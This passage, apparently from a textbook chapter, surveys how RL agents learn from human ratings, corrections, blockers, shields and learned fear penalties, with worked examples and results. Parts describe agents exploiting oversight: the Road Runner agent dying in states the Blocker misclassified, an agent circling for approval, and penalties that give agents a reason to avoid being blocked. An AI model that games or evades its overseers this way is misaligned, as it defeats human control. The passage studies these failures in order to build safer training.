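With Advise, an agent may still repeat a mistake that the task's reward favours. The labels stay in the count, so experience doesn't overwrite them as it overwrites a potential. But the agent's own probabilities become more extreme as it learns, and if experience has made it nearly certain that the shortcut through the hazard is best, a few "wrong" labels will not outweigh that.

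### The same move, praised and scolded

Advise assumes that a trainer's judgment of an action doesn't depend on what the agent usually does. TAMER also learns a single rating for each action in each state, although Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

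Each dog followed a script. It walked the route that matched its description twice, then took the "alright" route on the third walk. Everyone therefore saw the same first move from the same square on the third walk, and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

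People tended to praise the step when it improved on bad behaviour and to punish it otherwise. The difference in feedback was statistically significant between the bad dog and each of the other two, but not between the alright dog and the good dog.

A rating that depends on what the agent usually does resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. In the grid, a trainer who follows the advantage would praise going back from C to B at first but criticize it later, because its advantage changes sign as the agent learns. If the agent always steps down from C and moves correctly everywhere else, the value of C is −10. Going back to B only delays the fall, so it is worth −8.1 and has an advantage of +1.9. Once the agent has learned to go right at C, the value of C is 9 and going back is worth 7.29, for an advantage of −1.71.

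The advantage of the correct move also shrinks as the agent adopts it. Going right has an advantage of +19 for the agent that always falls, +9.5 for one that falls half the time, and 0 for one that never falls. Trainers do tend to give less feedback as an agent improves, although tiredness could also explain that.

People's feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. The alright dog acted as it always had, so its action had an advantage of 0, but people gave it −18.3. They apparently wanted to punish consistently mediocre behavior as well as behavior that got worse.

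### COACH: the trainer supplies the advantage

If ratings are approximately advantages, an algorithm can use them where it would otherwise need an estimate of the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues do this in COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each rating, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × rating × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more probable. A positive rating moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative rating moves them in the opposite direction. This is the ordinary policy-gradient update, with a person's judgement in place of a calculated advantage.

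MacGlashan and colleagues show that the method converges to a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves) if the ratings equal the advantages on average. This still holds if the trainer subtracts the same amount from the ratings of all actions in a state. A trainer who is strict about every action could therefore still teach the right policy, and the owners of the alright dog may have been strict in this way.

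The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer pressed buttons for +1, +4 or −1, and the algorithm applied each press to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also gave some credit to older actions. For +1 and −1, this credit halved with about every half second further back in time. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reward a whole sequence of actions.

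The trainer taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or backing away from it, each in under two minutes. In one lesson, the trainer used a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons, including the one with the lure. It also tended to forget what it had learned, and MacGlashan and colleagues designed a test that shows why. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick presses that added up to a large rating, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. But when the trainer praised it with a single press, which gave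 a smaller rating than before, it drove forward.

Suppose TAMER predicts a rating of 5 for staying and 4 for moving. If the trainer praises staying with one press, which means a rating of 1, a step size of 0.5 lowers the prediction for staying to 3, below the prediction for moving. The praise lowers the prediction because the rating was less than TAMER predicted. In COACH, any positive rating makes the action more probable, so a trainer can gradually give less praise without undoing the lesson.

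These trials show that the method can work on a real robot, but they don't show how well it works for most people. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew the algorithm and used the teaching strategies it was designed for.

### When the trainer rates differently

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) asked what COACH learns if a trainer gives something other than an advantage. They considered a trainer who reports the immediate reward of each move, and one who gives 1 if the move matches the intended policy and 0 if it doesn't. They concluded that COACH can settle on a poor policy in both cases because it ignores the discount factor γ.

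In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, and going right earns 10 and then nothing. If γ is 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 10, so right is better. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, compares 14 with 10, and goes left. The two algorithms would agree for any γ above 0.6, because left is then better.

The corrected version, E-COACH (episodic COACH), multiplies the rating on move t of an attempt by γᵗ, so later ratings count for less. Every earlier action in the attempt keeps its full share of the credit for each new rating, and the record restarts with the next attempt. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback. The proof matters less for feedback that reports immediate rewards, since they cite evidence that people don't usually rate that way.

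The proof for the trainer who gives 1 or 0 assumes that a perfect agent collects a 1 on every move forever, which is false when a task has an end. In the grid, an agent at D that moves down to the goal gets a single 1 and the attempt ends. If it shuttles between D and C instead, it gets a 1 on every second move, which is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ and so on, or about 4.7. The agent therefore does better by circling for approval, like the bicycle. This loop is not certain to occur, since E-COACH did learn well from this kind of feedback in a 10-by-10 grid. If the trainer gives −1 instead of 0 for wrong moves, this particular loop is no longer worth more than reaching the goal.

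### A trainer who says only "more" or "less"

An agent that receives only a rating must find the better action itself. This is manageable with four possible moves, but a steering wheel has infinitely many positions, and a rating of "bad" rules out only one of them. In 2015, Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar designed a method for tasks with continuous actions like this. It is called COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans) and is unrelated to the algorithm of the same name by MacGlashan and colleagues. The trainer gives a directional correction, h, which is +1 for "more" and −1 for "less". The method uses no rewards or value estimates.

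The trainer says only which way to move the action, so the method sets the size of the step by predicting the trainer's next correction. If the trainer keeps saying "more" in a certain state, the action is probably still far from right, and a large step makes sense. If the trainer alternates between "more" and "less", the action is probably close, and a small step is better.

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, set out the update. The action and the prediction, H, are both weighted sums of features of the state. With a single feature equal to 1, each is just a number, and a correction changes them in two steps:

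new H = old H + β × (h − old H)

new action = old action + |new H| × h × e

The designer chooses the learning rate β and the largest step e. Suppose β = 0.5, e = 0.2, and both the action and H start at 0:

| Correction | New H | Change in the action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| More | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| Less | −0.125 | −0.025 | 0.225 |
| Less | −0.5625 | −0.1125 | 0.1125 |

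The first "less" changes the action only slightly. This is useful if the action was only slightly too large, or if the trainer pressed the wrong key. A trainer who wants a larger change can give a second "less", which has a much larger effect.

However, the method can respond too slowly when the person reverses the direction of their corrections. After six "more" signals in a row, H is 0.98, and the first "less" would move the action by under 0.002. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that adds a constant to |H| so that the step never shrinks to zero.

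Wout and colleagues also propose a variant in which the prediction depends on the action as well as the state. If a trainer says "more" when the action is 0.10 and "less" when it is 0.25, the variant treats these as consistent corrections of different actions rather than a change of mind. In simulated control tasks, they found that it learned faster than the original COACH, performed better in the end and coped better with wrong corrections.

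### Adding a memory

The original COACH needs a designer to choose features of the state, which is hard if the agent gets its input from a camera. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) replaced the weighted sums with a neural network in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*. When the trainer corrects an action a, the program computes a target, a + h × e, and trains the network to produce it in that state. For tasks with images, they first trained part of the network to compress pictures of the environment, a step the 2019 version did not need.

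Deep COACH has no prediction H. It stores each correction with its target in a memory and keeps retraining on random samples from it, much like experience replay. In tests with a simulated teacher, an agent with this memory learned more when 20% of the corrections were wrong than an agent without it learned when all of them were right. An agent without the memory uses each correction only once, and later training can erase what it learned.

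Ten people also trained agents in Cart-Pole and in Car Racing, where the agent drives around a track using an image from above. They first practiced each task for about five minutes. In Car Racing, each key changed several controls at once, so "forward" meant more accelerator and less brake. Agents taught by people or by the simulated teacher learned faster than DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, did from the reward. Agents taught by people performed worse than those taught by the simulated teacher, which made no mistakes in this comparison.

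An experienced teacher trained a Car Racing agent for about 75 minutes. The agent averaged 903 points over 20 evaluations of 100 random tracks each, just above the 900 at which the task counts as solved. Published scores for agents that learned from the reward ranged from 343 to 906. The method also worked on a real Duckiebot, a small robot car that learned to follow a road using its own camera.

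### Corrections that go out of date

Retraining on old corrections from the memory can work against later ones, because each stored target is only a step in the right direction. Suppose the right steering value in some state is 1 and the agent chooses 0. The trainer says "more", and with e = 0.2 the program stores 0.2 as the target. After further corrections the agent chooses 0.8. If it retrains on the old target, the update pulls its action back towards 0.2, although the trainer meant only that 0 was too low.

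*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the COACH methods that store past corrections. The usual precaution is to keep only recent corrections. Deep COACH, for example, kept the last 200 in Cart-Pole and the last 1,000 in Car Racing. But a program that discards old corrections can also lose what it learned from them.

Li and colleagues use the same corrections in CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), but treat each one as defining a set of acceptable actions. In the simplest version, these are all the actions closer to the corrected action than to the one the agent took. "More" at 0 then makes every action above 0.1 acceptable, so an agent that now chooses 0.8 already satisfies that correction. If the trainer later says "more" at 0.8 and "less" at 1.2, the new sets are everything above 0.9 and everything below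 1.1, so only actions between 0.9 and 1.1 satisfy all three corrections.

When an action has several dimensions, half of all possible actions satisfy this rule, so Li and colleagues usually narrow the set to a cone around the direction of the correction. Each training step starts from the probability the policy currently gives each action, then raises it for actions inside the set and lowers it for the rest.

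The method still depends on the step size. If the agent chooses 0.95 and the trainer says "more", the corrected action is 1.15 and the simplest set starts at 1.05, which excludes the right action. Li and colleagues prove that the sets close in on the right actions, but they assume that every set contains at least one right action.

They compared CLIC with an improved Deep COACH on four simulated robot tasks, using a programmed teacher that gave only directions. The table shows success rates in per cent:

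| Task | Deep COACH | CLIC, simple policy | CLIC, flexible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 52.0 | 73.3 | 85.3 |
| Square | 24.3 | 6.5 | 94.0 |
| Picking up a can | 69.3 | 89.0 | 98.3 |
| Lifting with two arms | 11.5 | 92.0 | 95.5 |
| Average | 39.3 | 65.2 | 93.3 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because Deep COACH also uses a simple policy, which produces a single action in each state. The sets helped in three tasks and did worse in the fourth. Much of the remaining gain comes from the flexible policy, which can represent several different actions for the same state. But a flexible policy does not help on its own. Diffusion Policy, which is flexible but treats each corrected action as an exact target, succeeded only 1.5% of the time with this feedback.

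### What each kind of feedback asks of the person

Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) argue in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* that the best kind of feedback depends on the person and the task, so an algorithm should accept several kinds. They cite a study in which people taught a robot arm both by ranking its movements and by adjusting it physically, in proportions that varied with the user and the task. In another study they cite, how well people assembled something by hand was almost unrelated to how well they could guide a robot through the same job.

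Their method converts each piece of feedback into a penalty on every action. If the teacher names the right action, that action gets a penalty of 0 and every other action gets 100. If the teacher says "avoid doors", the actions that would keep the agent further from doors than the one it chose get 0 and the others get 100. Standard methods then adjust the policy to keep the total penalty low.

Schmittle and colleagues assume only that following the feedback would close at least some fraction, α, of the gap between the agent's action and the best one. Their bound on the agent's total excess loss is proportional to 1/α, so it is twice as large when the feedback closes half the gap as when it closes all of it.

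Schmittle and colleagues tested three kinds of feedback on a simulated robot car that had to choose among 64 short paths through a house. The teacher named the best path, chose between two paths, or gave a rough instruction such as "avoid doors". In a house where the teacher wanted the car to avoid doors, all three kinds brought the car's excess cost close to zero within 5,000 steps. In two other houses, the excess cost levelled off well above zero with all three, which they attribute to a teacher that let too many small errors pass.

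The teachers were programs, so the test shows that the agent can learn from easier kinds of feedback, but not how much easier people find them. The demands on a person differ roughly as follows:

| Feedback | What the person has to know | Main difficulty for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the action was good | It has to find the better action, and the standard shifts as it improves |
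| Choice between two actions | Which one is better | It learns little about all the other actions |
| "More" or "less" | Which way the action was wrong | It has to work out how far to go |
| General instruction | What matters in the task | It has to work out which actions comply |
| Replacement action | The right action | It may copy the person's errors |

The algorithm affects how accurate the person has to be. Li and colleagues ran tests with a programmed teacher. When the teacher supplied the exact right action, Diffusion Policy succeeded 96.0% of the time and CLIC with cone-shaped sets 95.4%. When the teacher's actions contained random errors, Diffusion Policy fell to 34.0% and CLIC to 90.6%. A person who takes over a robot's controls makes similar errors, so the choice between an exact target and a set of actions matters for interventions too.

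A person may be able to give feedback without pressing a key. When people notice a mistake, their brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way, and electrodes on the scalp can record this *error-related potential*. A trained classifier can detect it in the recordings and send the agent a "bad" each time. The signal shows only that something looked wrong, so it has the same limits as any other rating, and a false alarm penalises a good move. Advise might suit this detector better than extra reward, because researchers can measure the classifier's accuracy in advance and use it to set C.

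## A person who blocks and penalises: three Atari games

A rating reaches the agent after it has made the mistake, which is too late if a single mistake could injure someone. In *Trial without Error*, William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans tried to train agents that never make certain mistakes, even at the start of training. A person oversees the agent as it plays and blocks bad moves before they take effect.

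At every step, the person sees the screen and the action that the agent proposes. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The program stores each screen and proposed action, along with whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these examples to imitate the person's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training, it permanently takes over from the person.

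Two of the researchers did the watching. It took about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up, and the Blocker then oversaw another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Nobody normally minds if an Atari agent loses a life, so the researchers declared one outcome in each game a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" |
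| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without the shot |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Another choice by the agent |

A person can prevent all three catastrophes at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error can come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

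The researchers consider a missed catastrophe worse than a false alarm. They suggest setting the Blocker to stop anything even slightly suspicious at first, then relaxing it until the agent can learn the game.

### The same penalty without the block

For comparison, the researchers trained agents with ordinary reward shaping. A person also blocked these agents' catastrophes during the first few hours. After that, the agents received the penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked them.

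In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty for a catastrophe exceeded the best return that any agent achieved, by 46 and 15,000 points respectively, so no later reward could make a catastrophe worthwhile. But in Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so an agent could make up for a catastrophe with other rewards. Unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty didn't cancel out.

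Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalty alone greatly reduced that number, but catastrophes never stopped in any of the three games. Agents that were both blocked and penalised caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. The blocked agents also seemed to learn faster and scored much better overall, even though blocking could have made the games more confusing, because an agent that chooses a blocked action sees the effect of a different one.

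The blocked agents also received the penalty, so the experiment shows only what blocking adds to a penalty. Later researchers studied what a penalty adds when actions are already blocked.

### Measuring the forgetting

Why would an agent go back to an action that cost it more than it could ever win? To find out, the researchers studied the Pong agent that had a Blocker, and counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe. One possible cause was chance, since the agent drew its actions at random from the policy's probabilities and would sometimes pick an unlikely one. Another was that continued training kept changing the policy. The researchers switched each of these off in turn and counted the attempted catastrophes per episode:

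| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

In normal training, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes. Removing the randomness from its choice of actions while it was still learning raised the rate, perhaps because an agent that always takes its first choice repeats a bad one until an update changes it. Switching off learning alone cut the rate to a quarter of normal, and switching off both learning and randomness cut it to zero. The agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, but further training kept undoing this. Even after it had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

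This is catastrophic forgetting. The Pong agent used A3C, a policy-gradient method that stores no old experience to retrain on, so without a block it had to cause a catastrophe occasionally to relearn that catastrophes are bad.

The evidence is good for Pong but inconclusive for the other games. The Space Invaders agent did have a store of a million past moves, and its catastrophes also continued with the penalty alone. Either forgetting or the reduced penalty might be the reason. The Pong test also has a small weakness. If the probability of a catastrophic action varies so widely, the result with learning off could depend on when the researchers froze the policy.

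A permanent Blocker makes the agent's forgetting harmless, because the memory of what counts as a catastrophe sits in a separate network that the agent's training doesn't touch. (Intrinsic fear also uses a separate network, but to penalise the agent instead of blocking it.)

### When the classifier is wrong

The Pong Blocker worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes are more varied, and because an agent can score more by losing a life at the right moment and replaying part of Level 1 than by moving on to Level 2.

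An early version of the Road Runner Blocker kept deaths rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had found cases that the classifier misjudged. The agent received a penalty only when the Blocker blocked an action, so a death that the Blocker missed brought no extra penalty, and the game's own reward encouraged the agent to repeat it.

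The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 for an agent without oversight. The researchers had aimed for zero deaths, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames.

### The cost of watching

The researchers estimated the person's time with a simple formula:

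time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds over each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The middle number, observations per catastrophe, was small only because a beginner blunders often. After 200,000 frames, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with an agent that good, the time would have been 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Overseeing a better agent takes longer because the person has to watch more safe moves between dangerous ones.

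An agent can also avoid the places where the person needs examples. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to blocks by staying to the left of the leftmost barrier, so it never had a chance to shoot the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting the missing examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, and the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

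An agent that asks for help only when necessary would save most of this time, but it has to detect when help is necessary. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They also showed that if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent can ask on a shrinking share of steps while its performance approaches the best possible.

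*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that also have to earn a high reward and can never start again. The agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and assumes that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. But the guarantee is weak for complicated environments. If n numbers describe the state, the bound on how far the agent falls behind its mentor over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). With n = 10, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step would take about four million times as many steps, and describing an Atari screen by its pixels takes thousands of numbers. An agent may do much better than its bound.

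The effort of watching remains a problem in robotics, where Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call it a "human bottleneck". Some researchers now hand more of the overseer's job to software. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a model that detects when a robot has stopped making progress and corrects it, which substantially reduced human interventions. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to give back control, with a person as a backstop. But *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that even as interventions fall, people may spend more time on labels, audits and maintaining the automatic checks.

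### Blocking by calculation

If the designer has a model of the environment, a program can calculate which actions to block, an approach called *shielding*. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that calculates the risk of every action in every state. The risk is the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state even if it acts as safely as possible after that action. The designer sets a limit, such as a 5% risk within 15 steps, and the shield blocks every action above it. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows the least risky ones.

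This kind of shield works from the first step of training and needs no examples of catastrophes. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shielded agents stayed within their safety limits throughout training. They learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents in most environments, and much more slowly in two where the agent had to cross a bridge.

The model is hard to get. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent explores, their program estimates these probabilities and updates the shield. Suppose the program has narrowed an action's risk to between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent may never collect the data that would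 show it to be safe. An optimistic shield allows the action, but the agent may then exceed the limit. Some trial and error is therefore still needed when the probabilities are unknown.

### Newer tests of a penalty alone

Forgetting is only one way a penalty can fail. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) trained agents to cross a grid in which some squares occasionally contained lava. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for stepping into lava. Most agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, learned not to move at all.

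Shperberg and colleagues then added a table of every catastrophic action the agent had taken, and blocked any action in the table. The agent still had to make each mistake once, but it never repeated one, and it learned the best route. When ten agents shared a table, they learned about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. Entries in the table are never lost, but they only help when the agent returns to exactly the same state. The method also needs a detector to identify which action was at fault, and Shperberg and colleagues gave the agent that information directly.

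A penalty can also teach an agent to avoid more than the intended mistake. Many games have actions that are useless in almost every situation, and designers can penalise these actions or remove them from the agent's choices, which is called *masking*. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) reports that masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, while penalised agents sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

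Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Suppose an agent has to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". In the corridor, "descend" is useless, so each update makes it less probable. The network uses the same weights for the corridor and the staircase, so the action also becomes less probable at the staircase, even before the agent first reaches it. With n actions, its probability at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where K is the total effect of these updates. If there are 10 actions and K has reached 5, the agent will choose "descend" there less than once in 1,400 tries.

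The proof covers a simplified network, but experiments with deep networks in two games, Craftax and MiniHack, showed the same exponential decline. Shared weights cause both forgetting, where updates from other situations erase a correction, and suppression, where a correction spreads to situations in which it doesn't belong.

Masking avoids the suppression, but the agent doesn't learn where each action is valid. In these games, its performance collapsed when the masks were removed. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to also predict which actions were valid, much as the Blocker learned from a person. The agent scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 43.9 with the true ones.

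### Does penalising a blocked action help?

In the six-square grid, an agent that receives no penalty for a blocked move can learn to value "down" at C as highly as the safe move that replaces it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this need not matter. A *safety filter* is a program that replaces unsafe actions. If it stops every unsafe action and no others, and stays on after training, the best policy an agent can learn under it earns as much as the best safe policy.

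They tested this on two tasks with a simulated car. One filter checked in simulation whether the car could still stop safely after each proposed action. It allowed no violations in any of the five runs per task, and the final returns matched or beat those of agents trained without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods without a filter.

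The theorem is about where training ends up, and a penalty may still help the agent get there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the highest safe steering value is 1, the filter turns both 1.5 and 3 into 1. The agent gets the same reward for both, so it can't learn from the reward that 1.5 was closer to being safe. A penalty equal to the square of the correction would be 0.25 for 1.5 and 4 for 3, so the agent could learn to lower its steering value towards 1.

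With A2C, another policy-gradient method, this penalty clearly improved results in balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone, and slightly improved them in managing a building's energy use. It made results slightly worse in a navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles. This comparison used the best of four penalty strengths for each task, which favours the penalty. In the pendulum task, too strong a penalty could make results much worse.

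Other tests also support adding a penalty. In the benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), switching to a fail-safe action and penalising the agent was among the best methods. Training suffered if the program recorded the replacement as the agent's own choice. A newer method, in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combines a filter with a penalty equal to the size of the correction. It stores the proposed action for training the policy and the executed action for learning how the environment works.

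The penalty matters most if someone later removes the filter. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and angle. Some drones trained without a filter, with or without a penalty for breaking a limit. Others trained with a filter, started each attempt from a safe state, and received a penalty for the size of each correction. The highest possible return was 250:

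| Training | Training steps that broke a limit | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

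The drone still broke a limit on two steps out of three with the violation penalty that worked best (second row). The filter nearly eliminated violations during training, but each step took about five times as long to compute. With the filter on, the final returns differ by less than the variation between test flights.

The last column shows how much the drones had come to depend on the filter. Drones trained with a weak correction penalty could barely fly the course without it, while a penalty of 10 or more prevented this. But every drone broke safety limits when the filter was off, and the high returns in the first two rows come from flights with such violations.

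Penalising blocked actions gives the agent a reason to avoid the block as well as the mistake, which is a drawback if the detector is imperfect. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), whom *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites, showed that Q-learning teaches an agent neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them. Penalising each block removes that neutrality. With a perfect detector, the agent can escape the penalty only by acting safely, but with a learned classifier like the one in Road Runner, it can also escape by finding more mistakes that the classifier fails to block.

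## A learned penalty for nearing past disasters: intrinsic fear

A classifier trained on past disasters can lower an agent's reward whenever the agent gets close to another one. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) call this penalty *intrinsic fear* in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. It doesn't require a way to override the agent, such as the Blocker in the Atari experiments, which could stop a dangerous move before it took effect. The title's curse is a cycle in which an agent learns to avoid a disaster, stops collecting data about it, forgets it and then repeats it.

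### Why a bigger penalty doesn't stop the cycle

Lipton and colleagues worked with the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with experience replay and replaces the table of action values with a neural network.

Suppose the replay buffer holds the latest million moves, 1,000 of which ended in disaster, and the network trains on random batches of 32. About one batch in 30 will include a disaster. Once the agent has improved and only 10 disasters remain in the buffer, about one batch in 3,000 will include one. After a million moves without a disaster, the buffer contains none.

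Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 makes no difference once the buffer holds no disasters, because the penalty applies only to disasters stored there. Keeping every experience in the buffer only delays the problem, because disasters become an ever smaller share of its contents. The Pong agent in the previous section kept returning to the forbidden zone even though the penalty exceeded anything it could win.

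### How the agent learns to be afraid

The method needs a detector that recognises a disaster after it has happened. Nobody has to say in advance which situations lead to one.

When the detector reports a disaster, the program puts the last k states of the attempt into a *danger buffer* and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The number k is the *fear radius*. If an attempt ends in disaster after 100 moves and k is 5, the last five states count as dangerous and the other 95 as safe. If the attempt lasted fewer than k moves, all its states count as dangerous.

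A second neural network, the fear model, learns to tell the two kinds of state apart. After every move, it trains on a batch taken half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer. Its output, F, is a score between 0 and 1. The program subtracts this score, multiplied by a *fear factor* λ, from the number that Q-learning trains towards:

target = reward + γ × best Q in the next state − λ × F(next state)

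With λ = 40, the agent receives a penalty of 20 for moving into a state with a score of 0.5, and 40 for the disaster itself. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 because this made training more stable.

The danger buffer breaks the cycle by keeping old disasters in the fear model's training data. The fear model is also a neural network and could forget them, but half of each batch it trains on comes from the buffer, however rarely the agent now gets into trouble. The agent is also penalized for entering the danger zone, even if it leaves unharmed. If the Q-network starts to drift back towards an old mistake, the penalties from these near misses correct it before the agent has another disaster. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent scolding a child for running with a knife.

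The score ranks states by danger, but it can greatly overstate the probability of a disaster because the two buffers are sampled equally. A state that makes up the same share of both buffers gets a score of 0.5, even if the safe buffer holds 99 times as many states and only 1% of visits to that state came shortly before a disaster.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a counterpart to the danger buffer for language models. A second model labels each position in a language model's reasoning as safe or unsafe while the reasoning unfolds. After two unsafe labels in a row, the program treats the reasoning as a mistake and stores the unsafe opening in a buffer for later training. Unlike the danger buffer, which is meant to preserve old failures, this buffer tracks those of the current model.

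### What the penalty can cost

Intrinsic fear changes the reward, so it could also change which policy is best. The 2018 revision of the paper bounds how much worse the new best policy can be under the original reward.

Suppose the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. F is at most 1, and an accurate fear model outputs 0 for every other state, so the penalty lowers this policy's average reward per move by at most λε. An agent that finds the best policy under the penalised reward does at least as well under that reward, and removing the penalty can only raise its average. On the original task, it therefore earns at least the best possible average minus λε.

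If the fear factor λ is 0.5 and the best policy spends a fraction ε = 0.01 of its time in danger, the loss is at most 0.005 per move. That is negligible if the best policy earns 1 per move, but it is half the reward if points are rare and the best policy earns 0.01. A larger fear factor weakens the guarantee. With λ = 40 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is useless once the best policy spends 2.5% of its time in danger, because 40 × 0.025 = 1 and the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

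An earlier version of the theorem covered only the case ε = 0. If the best policy never enters a danger state and the fear model is accurate, the best policy doesn't change.

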